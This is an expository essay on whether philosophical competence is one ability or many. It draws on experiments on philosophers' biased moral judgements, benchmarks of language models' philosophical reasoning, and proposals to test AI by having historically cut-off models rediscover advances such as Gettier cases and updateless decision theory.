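Philosophers often test theories against judgements about imagined cases, such as a driver who sees a real barn among fake ones. Since the early 2000s, experimenters have reported that irrelevant details can sway these judgements. Many philosophers replied that the experiments had tested people without philosophical training, and that philosophers should do better, much as lawyers judge legal cases better than laypeople do. This reply became known as the expertise defence.

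*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected all three groups to a similar degree. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) gave philosophers a better chance to show their expertise. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

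Each participant rated two cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was Switch, in which someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker seem to have judged the switch more harshly to match. As a result, 45% of those who read Push first gave both cases the same rating, compared with 24% of those who read Switch first.

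The philosophers' ratings shifted with the order of the cases about as much as everyone else's. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, 42% and 52% did. There were only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that specialising helps.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The order effect was also not detectably different for philosophers who already knew the cases, called themselves experts on them, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

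Wording mattered even more than order. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other would have a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% when the same options described how many would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

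Order may also affect which general principles philosophers endorse, but this is less certain. The doctrine of double effect says that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. In 2015, about 60% endorsed it after both. Schwitzgebel (2015) nevertheless suggested that experts' judgements might not be stable enough to support philosophical theories, in a reply to two published critiques that granted both made valuable points.

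A later experiment, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, was slightly more favorable to philosophers. It tested five kinds of irrelevant influence on moral philosophers and laypeople. The overall effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but not significantly so. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more strongly that he should do so when the question mentioned the swimmers he would save than when it mentioned the fisherman he would kill, while philosophers showed no significant difference. In reply to a question from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's side, one of the two experimenters conceded that the laypeople's result would not be significant after correcting for testing five effects at once. Horvath and Wiegmann also point out that nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases philosophers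 will resist.

Philosophers' skill with words is uneven in a similar way. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes experiments in which professional philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at ignoring a word's usual implications where they don't apply. Yet the philosophers were just as likely as the undergraduates to let a word's dominant meaning influence how they understood a rarer one, a bias that this skill should prevent.

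These experiments measure stability, which is only one part of competence. A philosopher whose verdict on Switch depends on which cases came before it may still be very good at working out what follows from each verdict, and a dogmatist's verdicts can be perfectly stable and wrong. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* argues that the debate has used the idea of expertise too loosely, and partly defends philosophers' expertise. But if one general ability underlay all philosophical work, years of training should have made philosophers' judgements about familiar cases at least a little steadier.

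### What a philosophy degree does

There is better evidence that studying philosophy improves other kinds of reasoning. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) used records of 649,511 American students, 4,843 of whom majored in philosophy. Philosophy attracts people who already read and argue well. A student one standard deviation above average on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test, had 57% greater odds of majoring in it. Prinzing and Vazquez therefore compared students at the end of college after adjusting for their scores at the beginning.

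Philosophy majors averaged 573 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and other students averaged 540, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. On the LSAT, a law school admissions test that mostly measures logical reasoning, philosophy majors averaged 157 and other students 155, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. Philosophy ranked first among 57 majors on both the verbal GRE and the LSAT. It ranked 30th on the mathematical part of the GRE, where its majors did no better than other students.

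The SAT has no section on logic, so the adjustment may have missed some of the logical ability that philosophy students already had. Even so, these results are fairly good evidence that training in philosophy carries over to reading and logic, though not to mathematics. They don't show that studying ethics makes someone better at decision theory, because none of the tests covers philosophy. Philosophers do well on logic tests but are as easily swayed as other academics by the wording of a moral question, so training seems to improve only some of the abilities that philosophy requires.

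### Opinions that go together

Philosophers' answers to different survey questions tend to go together, which could be mistaken for a sign of general ability. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, for instance, David Bourget and David Chalmers found that philosophers who believed in God were also more likely to deny that the mind is physical and to believe that people have a kind of free will that determinism would rule out.

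Answers would cluster like this if one skill led people to correct answers on many questions, but a single mistaken assumption would also produce a cluster. The survey can't show which clusters are correct. It measures opinion, and philosophers with opposite opinions can be equally skilled.

Researchers can try to connect people's philosophical views to their reasoning ability by also giving them tests with known answers. *Certain Philosophical Views Correlate with Reasoning Errors …even among PhDs* reports that people who hold some views make more mistakes on such tests. This might be a slight reason to doubt those views. However, people who reason badly can still hold true beliefs, and something in their upbringing might explain both the belief and the mistakes.

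### Tests of language models

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues separated skill from opinion more cleanly in a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some questions test capability, such as what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends in a given case, and all decision theorists accept the same answers. Others test attitude by asking what one should actually do, which decision theorists dispute. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory (EDT), and their attitudes were consistent across different types of question.

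This correlation is weak evidence for EDT, because more philosophers in the 2009 survey favoured taking both boxes, as CDT recommends, than taking one. Skill doesn't seem to lead people and models to the same answer. The models might instead have picked up their attitudes from the text they were trained on or from how companies trained them afterwards. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's, so the correlation may no longer hold.

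Some of the same researchers then tried to measure philosophical skill without knowing the right answers. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) reasoned that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when you know what the argument is replying to. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection about infinite populations is irrelevant to someone who has assumed a finite one. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts about ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and other subjects, each rated for quality by experts. The researchers have models rate the same critiques and compare their ratings with the experts'.

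One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, and the second is that Aunt Dahlia is never wrong about anything. The conclusion is that Bertie does have this duty.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave it almost no credit, because that premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is directed at the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they should. The experts gave this one nearly full marks. Claude Opus 4 mistakenly rated the first critique's strength at 0.9 out of 1.

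Cooper and colleagues found that more generally capable models agreed more with the experts, as one would expect if philosophical judgement were part of general intelligence. But letting models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which had helped greatly with mathematics and programming, typically didn't help here. That suggests that some of what models learn from problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to judging arguments.

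Both findings need some caution. Most of the model-written critiques are weak and almost all of the researchers' long ones are strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a high score largely measures agreement with one person. And a score for the whole dataset can't show whether models that judge ethics well also judge decision theory well.

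A test of moral reasoning found a clearer split between abilities. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed between 10 and 30 points that a good answer should cover. Even leading models missed many of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this was unfair, since a sensible answer to a dilemma doesn't mention everything relevant. They asked models to do what the philosophers had done and write the list. An automated judge then checked what share of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance, appeared in each model's list and in its ordinary answer:

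| Model | List | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

The last two models are far smaller than the others. They list the relevant considerations almost as well but leave out many more of them when they write an answer. So knowing what matters in a dilemma and using that knowledge seem to be different abilities, and only the second differs much between small and large models.

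Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than people had thought. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18 points on average. But listing considerations is the easiest part of moral reasoning to do by brute force. A long list has more chances to include a philosopher's point, and the writer doesn't have to decide what to do when points conflict. Models also have their own version of the order effect. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

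Other researchers now design their tests to measure knowledge and its use separately. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give models one task on understanding theories of law and another on applying them in legal reasoning. Judges who hold different theories can reach different decisions from the same statutes and precedents, so a model that can describe the theories but not apply them would be of limited use to judges.

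### Is philosophy a science like the others?

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard certain problems are to solve approximately. Theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) along with other AI proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. So it is no longer plausible that AI lags in philosophy simply because it can't come up with anything original.

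A month later, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. If philosophical competence came with general intelligence, one might expect it to have improved as fast as mathematical ability. But philosophy has no proof checker, so models may have improved at it more than anyone can tell.

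The gap would be surprising on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, summarises that view and works out what it implies for AI. Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Its methods overlap heavily with theirs, and it advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than through rare flashes of vision.

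On this view, an AI that can use scientific methods should also be able to use philosophical ones, since the two are much the same. And if philosophy progresses in small steps, developers can set many copies of an AI to work on different parts of a problem at once, as they can in the sciences. The post's author still thinks Wei Dai, who has long argued the opposite, is more likely to be right.

Dai replies that mathematics has logic and set theory as formal accounts of how it works, and science has Solomonoff induction. These accounts are very imperfect, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Dai thinks this is because people understand the nature of mathematics and science much better than that of philosophy, and that this understanding also helps them make faster progress in these subjects and build AIs that are good at them. If philosophy were just another science, it would be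 odd for people to understand it so much less well than the others.

The recent proofs support Dai on one point. People can trust a long AI-written proof because a program can check it line by line, and such programs exist because logicians worked out exactly what a proof is. But biologists made great progress without formalising their methods, because they could check their ideas against living things. A defender of Williamson could say that philosophy's problem is the lack of a good way to check its ideas, rather than the lack of a formal theory. The lack of a good check would still be an important difference from the other sciences, and it would hinder the training of an AI as much as the lack of a formal theory would.

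Readers of the post suggested other differences. One said that philosophers can never ignore that they work through words and concepts. Someone objected that the other sciences also do this, so the difference may be only one of degree. The reader answered that geometers define points and lines and then get on with their work, whereas philosophers also have to question the categories they use. Another reader thought philosophy is distinctive in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, since contradictions are less obvious than in mathematics and there is no feedback from reality.

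Some philosophical questions might also require consciousness, while others don't. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that only a conscious being can understand consciousness well enough to learn certain facts about it, or see why pain is bad. An AI without feelings could then be excellent at logic and decision theory but unable to understand part of ethics. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up most of the relevant intuitions, and that if this isn't enough, people could build conscious AIs for the purpose. To do that, people would have to decide which machines are conscious, which is itself one of the disputed questions.

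### Being able to and being disposed to

An AI could have all the abilities that philosophy requires and still not use them as people would want. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* therefore distinguishes capability from disposition. An AI has the capability if it is good at the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it does that kind of philosophy when deciding what to do. For example, an AI might predict exactly which emotional appeals people would call manipulative after careful thought, but follow a different standard of its own.

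Carlsmith, who wrote the essay, expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability by default, since an AI that is better than people at everything will be better at this too. Carlsmith therefore worries mainly about disposition. But the capability could arrive too late if people need philosophical help from AIs well before AIs become superintelligent.

The distinction makes test results harder to interpret. A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability and doesn't use it. Zhu and Lazar give the second explanation for part of the gap between lists and answers. A high score shows that a model can do something when asked, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model will do unprompted. Oesterheld and colleagues came closer to measuring disposition when they asked models what one should do in a Newcomb-like problem, but only as the models expressed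 it in words.

Carlsmith also explains why a good disposition may be harder to produce in philosophy than in other work that lacks quick feedback. Researchers can't quickly check a forecast about the next twenty years, but they can check the same forecaster's predictions for next month. An argument that a new AI is safe to release resembles arguments about earlier releases, whose outcomes people know. Ethics has no such substitute, because researchers can find out which views philosophers came to share but not whether they were right to share them.

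Carlsmith's suggestions include training AIs on examples of people extending a concept while facing a real decision, something academic papers seldom record. Researchers could also let an AI reflect on its values, or even modify itself, in a secure setting and observe the result. Carlsmith would train related skills too, including logic, legal analysis, well-calibrated forecasting and sensitivity to language. This last proposal fits the view that philosophical competence consists of many abilities, most of which people also use outside philosophy.

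### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and describes two plans for doing so. The first plan starts from the observation that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though few could have written it.

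Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach, and developers would modify the AIs to earn better grades. This should eventually produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could also repeat this process several times with different AIs and trust the conclusions on which they converged.

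The plan assumes that philosophical competence is at least close to one ability, because each grader has to pick a successor that is better overall. If it is many abilities, a successor might be better at building arguments but worse at noticing which intuitions matter. Graders who pay more attention to arguments would promote it, and after several rounds the neglected ability could largely disappear. Even if each round had a 95% chance of preserving what matters, ten independent rounds would preserve it only about 60% of the time.

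The first step has some support. Four of the raters in Cooper and colleagues' project gave a critique of approval voting overall ratings between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1. So experts can agree closely about the quality of an argument, at least if they work together and use the same detailed instructions. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that human graders may share biases that careful reflection doesn't remove, and graders are unlikely to notice a shared bias in the AIs they promote.

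Another doubt, raised by Bentham's Bulldog, is that the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. Different ladders of increasing skill would then lead to different conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog replies by comparing philosophy to biology, where anyone with enough competence can see that the theory of evolution is true. This comparison assumes that competence works the same way in both subjects. But biologists can look at fossils and DNA, and part of their competence is knowing how to use such evidence.

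### Choosing the methods that win elsewhere

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, proposed the second plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising. Developers would train many superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", a set of principles for forming beliefs. The AIs might differ in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or prefer general principles, how much they value simplicity over a close fit with the data, and how they draw philosophical conclusions from evidence about the physical world. The developers would see which AIs did best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask those AIs the philosophical questions.

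This proposal relies more than any other on competence being one ability. It requires that whatever makes an AI good at finding proofs and predicting elections also makes it good at ethics. There is little evidence for this. Philosophy students' gains on tests of logic and reading show transfer in the opposite direction, from philosophy to subjects with known answers. Cooper and colleagues found that long reasoning usually didn't help models judge arguments. This is weak evidence against the proposal, though the models Shulman has in mind would be far more capable.

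The contest also can't help us choose between methods that give the same answers wherever anyone can check. Suppose two constitutions are identical except that one gives great weight to the intuition that it is wrong to push the hiker in front of the boxcar. AIs that follow them will make the same forecasts and find the same proofs, so they will tie even though they disagree about Push. The contest is more informative about habits that matter both where answers can be checked and where they can't. If AIs that trust elegant principles over awkward data keep making bad forecasts, that is some reason to distrust elegance in ethics as well. But it doesn't show how much to distrust it, since an elegant moral theory may go wrong for different reasons than an elegant economic one.

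Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning may not be enough if an AI starts with the wrong moral intuitions, but hopes that superintelligent AIs would lack some common human biases, such as caring roughly as much about a thousand victims as about a million because nobody can picture either number. Another hope is that developers could combine the views of several winning AIs, so that no single AI's quirks would decide the result.

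Developers could run both plans and trust the answers where they agree. Pascal was right to be reassured when Fermat's method gave the same division of the stakes as his own, because the two methods were quite different. AIs that all learned from the same human writing would be less independent, and might agree only because they inherited the same mistake. Shulman's contest would be more convincing if it included some philosophy. Philosophers agree on a few results, such as Gettier's refutation of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and developers could check which constitutions lead an AI that doesn't know these results to reach them.

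## Testing AI on past advances it has not seen

In a **rediscovery test**, researchers test whether an AI can do philosophy by keeping all knowledge of a past advance from it and seeing whether it arrives at the advance independently. Any current language model could explain what is wrong with the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but this wouldn't show that it can do philosophy, because its training data includes many discussions of Gettier's counterexamples.

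This suits philosophy because later thinkers have already judged many past advances. Philosophers may argue for decades about whether a model's new answer to Newcomb's problem is any good. But they have had sixty years to defend the old definition of knowledge against Gettier, and almost all of them have given it up.

Nobody seems to have run a rediscovery test on a philosophical advance. The attempts so far are in physics and machine learning, and most of their difficulties would affect a philosophical test too.

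### The Einstein Test

In May 2026, five researchers proposed the Einstein Test, a way to check whether an AI can reproduce a scientific breakthrough such as relativity or evolution. The developers first submit their system's architecture and training procedure to a testing team. A committee of experts then chooses a breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. For special relativity, the collection would stop before 1905. The system can train on this material and consult it during the test, but the testers make sure it has no other source of knowledge.

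Next, the testers describe the problems that scientists of the time faced, without drawing attention to clues whose importance became obvious only later. This is hard to do. For example, the proposers suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But Einstein derived time dilation from special relativity, so the question already contains part of the answer.

A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. The team supplies any experimental result the system asks for, as long as scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. Otherwise, the system may suggest another approach. The test ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one or better. The proposal leaves open how much time a system should have and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

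According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The theory's central idea is that a person in a sealed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. But Einstein had this idea in 1907 and published it before 1911, so a model with Hassabis's cutoff might have read it and would then mainly have to find the mathematics. An earlier cutoff would test originality better.

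### Models that stop at a date

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something like this with a model of 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as light knocking electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. But Hla reports that it usually failed, and mostly imitated the language of its old books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

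Even the good answer is weak evidence, because a physicist in 1900, who did not know about photons, would have had little reason to prefer it to the model's other answers.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing such models on later inventions and discoveries, including Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. This is the closest thing to a proposal for a philosophical rediscovery test, but they haven't reported any results for it.

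They did test whether models like Talkie could write programs in Python, a language that appeared sixty years after the cutoff. The models got a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. All their correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting one, Talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but it is a smaller achievement than coming up with the idea of the computer, as Turing did.

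Talkie also has **leakage**, which is later knowledge getting into a model or prompt meant to exclude it. An earlier version could answer questions about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. This happens partly because libraries misdate some documents and old books often have modern introductions. AI-based software for transcribing scanned pages also sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software doesn't, but it makes so many spelling errors that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on its output performs only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raises this to about 70%.

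Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. When they taught it to answer questions, they accepted only answers made from the words of an old source passage and a short list of words like "the". They then collected 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025. TypewriterLM found descriptions of events after 1913 more surprising than earlier ones, as it should. They also asked several models to explain 1,744 of the events:

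| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events explained | Later events explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (Hla's model) | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0–0.2% |

The lower figures count only answers that also give the right year. The last column may understate leakage, because these models can't recall most of their training text. TypewriterLM could explain at most a fifth of the events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events equally well, its training data included text about roughly 3% of the later events, and the true figure could be higher if leaked text was scarce.

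Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that the library had dated by the year each series began. The same kind of error would ruin a test on Gettier, whose paper appeared in *Analysis*, a journal founded in 1933. If a catalogue dated every volume 1933, the paper would end up in the training data of a model with a cutoff of 1962.

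### Telling a model to forget

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1962 would be much cheaper. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 that its knowledge ended in a certain year, then asked whether an event from that year or later had occurred. It should always have answered no, but it did so only 72% of the time.

Models do worse when the later knowledge is only indirectly relevant to a question. On multiple-choice questions about outcomes that later events had changed, GPT-4o gave the answer appropriate to the cutoff 50.5% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the facts the model was supposed to ignore. The best of the new prompts raised the figure to 66.4% by having the model restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates before answering.

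These are old models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But in philosophy the influence of an advance is nearly always indirect. Gettier changed what people write about evidence and luck even when they don't mention him. So a modern model could construct a Gettier case while following an instruction to forget him, and nobody could tell from its answer whether it had reasoned or remembered. It might also avoid a good argument because it recognised the argument as too modern.

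### What a failure means

If a model with no leakage fails to discover quantum mechanics, it might be because language models can't make such discoveries, or just because this one is weak. On the harder part of a school science test, Hla's model got 23.9% right, about the same as guessing among four options. Talkie got 35.6%, and a modern model with only 4 billion parameters got 51.6%. If a person with a similar score failed to invent quantum mechanics, we wouldn't conclude much about human creativity.

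The historical models do poorly partly because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in the prose of about 1800, the score of Hla's model rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while modern models' scores fell. But the main difficulty is the shortage of old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the ones that proved famous theorems in 2026.

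They also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on text from the web, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie scored lower than its twin, though removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. A twin is a useful control because, if it can't do a task either, the historical model's failure may have nothing to do with its cutoff. However, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026) point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. Web text is also cleaner than text from old scans and covers different subjects.

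### New papers instead of old ones

Researchers can test stronger models on advances too recent for the models to have read about. The current version of *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,214 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference in 2025, after the models' training data ended. An earlier abstract by Mishra and colleagues instead described turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without technical terms.

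A language model rewrites each paper's abstract as a problem statement that leaves out the solution. A second model proposes a solution and revises it in response to criticism, some of it from a different model. An automated judge rated more than 70% of the proposals as successful, but less than 19% matched the paper's approach. The judge was also one of the models being tested, which is a reason for caution. But 20 human researchers also compared proposals with published solutions to newer problems, without knowing which was which. In the comparisons where they had a preference, they thought the model's proposal solved the problem better 73.5% of the time. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the researchers judged only whether they would plausibly work.

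The models did badly when the solution required an analogy from a different field. That is discouraging for philosophy, where advances sometimes come from such analogies. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, found their theory of logical uncertainty by treating probabilities as prices in a market.

This approach gives up the main attraction of a rediscovery test, because later thinkers haven't yet judged a paper from last year. In machine learning, an experiment can show whether a method works, but a new philosophical paper may remain controversial for decades. Philosophers therefore have to choose between old advances whose merit is settled, which only weak models can attempt without having seen them, and new ones that strong models can attempt but nobody can confidently grade.

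Scientists can also test AI in virtual worlds. ARIA (2026), a British agency that funds research, built a simple AI scientist that explores virtual worlds with different laws of nature, so it can't just recall the laws of ours. The designers of a virtual world can look up its laws to check whether the AI found them, but they can't look up the answer to a philosophical question, such as what knowledge is, in the same way.

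### Can language models jump?

Some researchers think these failures have a deeper cause than a shortage of text. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model couldn't invent general relativity even with everything Einstein knew. The argument uses three kinds of inference distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In deduction, we apply a rule to a case, as when we conclude that this apple will fall because all unsupported apples do. In induction, we find the rule by watching many apples fall. In abduction, we propose an explanation for something surprising, and that explanation may require a completely new rule.

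Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but that neither can explain Einstein's discovery. Newton's theory fitted every known observation except a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, so a system looking for a better fit would have had almost nothing to improve. Einstein couldn't deduce his principles either, since they were his starting point. He imagined someone falling from a roof, realised the person would feel no weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same thing. A language model has no bodily experience to draw on when imagining such a fall. Zahavy grants that it might derive the equations if given the principles, and proposes letting AI systems experiment in realistic simulated worlds.

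An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues supports part of this. According to 张, the team gave a model the orbits of planets in many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from the orbits, but it produced a different, wrong law for each solar system instead of one law for all of them.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are evidence on the other side. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) lists AI solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis and VP versus VNP, all within about two months. *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (爱范儿, 2026) describes how an AI helped refute the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture with a short counterexample. AI also refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős's that year. Mullainathan considers this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new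 abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities, but he adds that it combined ideas already in the literature.

Zahavy limits the proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences, and could reply that a mathematician's axioms are fixed before the work starts. Mathematicians also don't need to imagine physical experiences such as falling off a roof. The new proofs therefore don't refute the claim about general relativity, but they make it much harder to believe that a system trained mostly on text can't produce new concepts.

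Philosophy seems to have both kinds of discovery. Gettier refuted a general claim with a short counterexample, much as the AI did with the Jacobian conjecture. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closer to a new principle. Gettier's counterexample and UDT would therefore make a good pair of targets.

### Designing a test for philosophy

For Gettier, the training text should stop at the end of 1962. A model like Talkie wouldn't work, because its text stops at 1930, before most of the debate that Gettier joined. Levine and colleagues chose that cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States, so researchers would need publishers' permission to use them. Researchers should also search the text for "Gettier", since the name is rare enough for the search to catch most leaks, and check the printed date of every journal volume.

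For UDT, two cutoffs would be better than one. Nesov published counterfactual mugging in March 2009, and Dai introduced UDT that August. A model that finds UDT when trained on text up to February has done more by itself than one that needs text up to July, which has probably benefited from Nesov's puzzle. Old web text is plentiful, and Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, mostly for work on finance. The largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters, so someone would have to train a bigger one. They would also have to remove later comments from the old blog posts in its training data.

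The prompts should start with as little help as possible. Researchers would give the next one only if the model had failed, and record how much help it needed:

| Prompt | Gettier | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Here are ten definitions from recent philosophy. Discuss any that seem mistaken." | "Here are twelve puzzles about choice. What can we learn from them?" |
| Pointed | "If a belief is true and justified, is it always knowledge?" | "Is there one rule that a person could follow in all of these four puzzles?" |
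| Leading | "Describe a justified true belief that isn't knowledge." | "Should a person choose each act separately, or a policy for every situation?" |

The ten definitions should include some that have survived, so that the model can't assume every one is faulty. The twelve puzzles should include Newcomb's problem, the absent-minded driver, Sleeping Beauty and the prisoner's dilemma between identical players, mixed with eight that UDT doesn't help with. Grouping the first four would give away part of the discovery, which is seeing that they belong together. The prompts shouldn't mention computer programs, because Dai reached UDT by imagining that the chooser was one.

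People who know the answer are bad at noticing hints in a prompt, so the researchers could take some of the wording from examination papers of the period, then try the prompts on students who haven't studied the subject. If many students find the answer after the open prompt, either the prompt contains too many hints or the discovery was easier than people think. The students' success rate would also provide a human baseline for the model. The researchers should fix the prompts and the number of attempts beforehand, and the model should choose which of its answers to submit. Otherwise a grader could pick out one lucky sentence from thousands, as someone could have done with the independent pulses of light.

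To pass the Gettier test, a model would have to describe a belief that is true, justified by the standards of the definition, and clearly not knowledge. It should also explain why the case refutes the definition and construct another on a different subject. Its cases needn't share the details of Gettier's. Before Gettier, Bertrand Russell had described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Russell's example should stay in the training text, since Gettier could have read it, but repeating it wouldn't be enough. The model would have to notice that the man's belief is justified and that the case is therefore a problem for the definition.

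For UDT, graders should look separately for its two main ideas, choosing policies and treating a choice as one that every copy makes. The model should then apply its rule to new cases. The published solution to the absent-minded driver problem is to continue with probability 2/3, and a model could have memorised that. But suppose home is worth 6 and the motel is worth 2. The plan of continuing with probability *p* is then worth

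6*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*² = 6*p* − 4*p*²,

which is largest at *p* = 3/4. Anyone can check this answer, including philosophers who think UDT is wrong.

Several epistemologists could grade the Gettier answers and several decision theorists the UDT answers, including some who reject UDT. The graders should see the model's work mixed with the students', all rewritten in the same plain style, and grade it before discussing it with each other. For Gettier, a second group without philosophical training could read just the stories and say whether the person in each one has knowledge. This group could also do the job of the research assistant in the Einstein Test. The testers could pass on the model's questions about how people would describe a case and report the group's answers.

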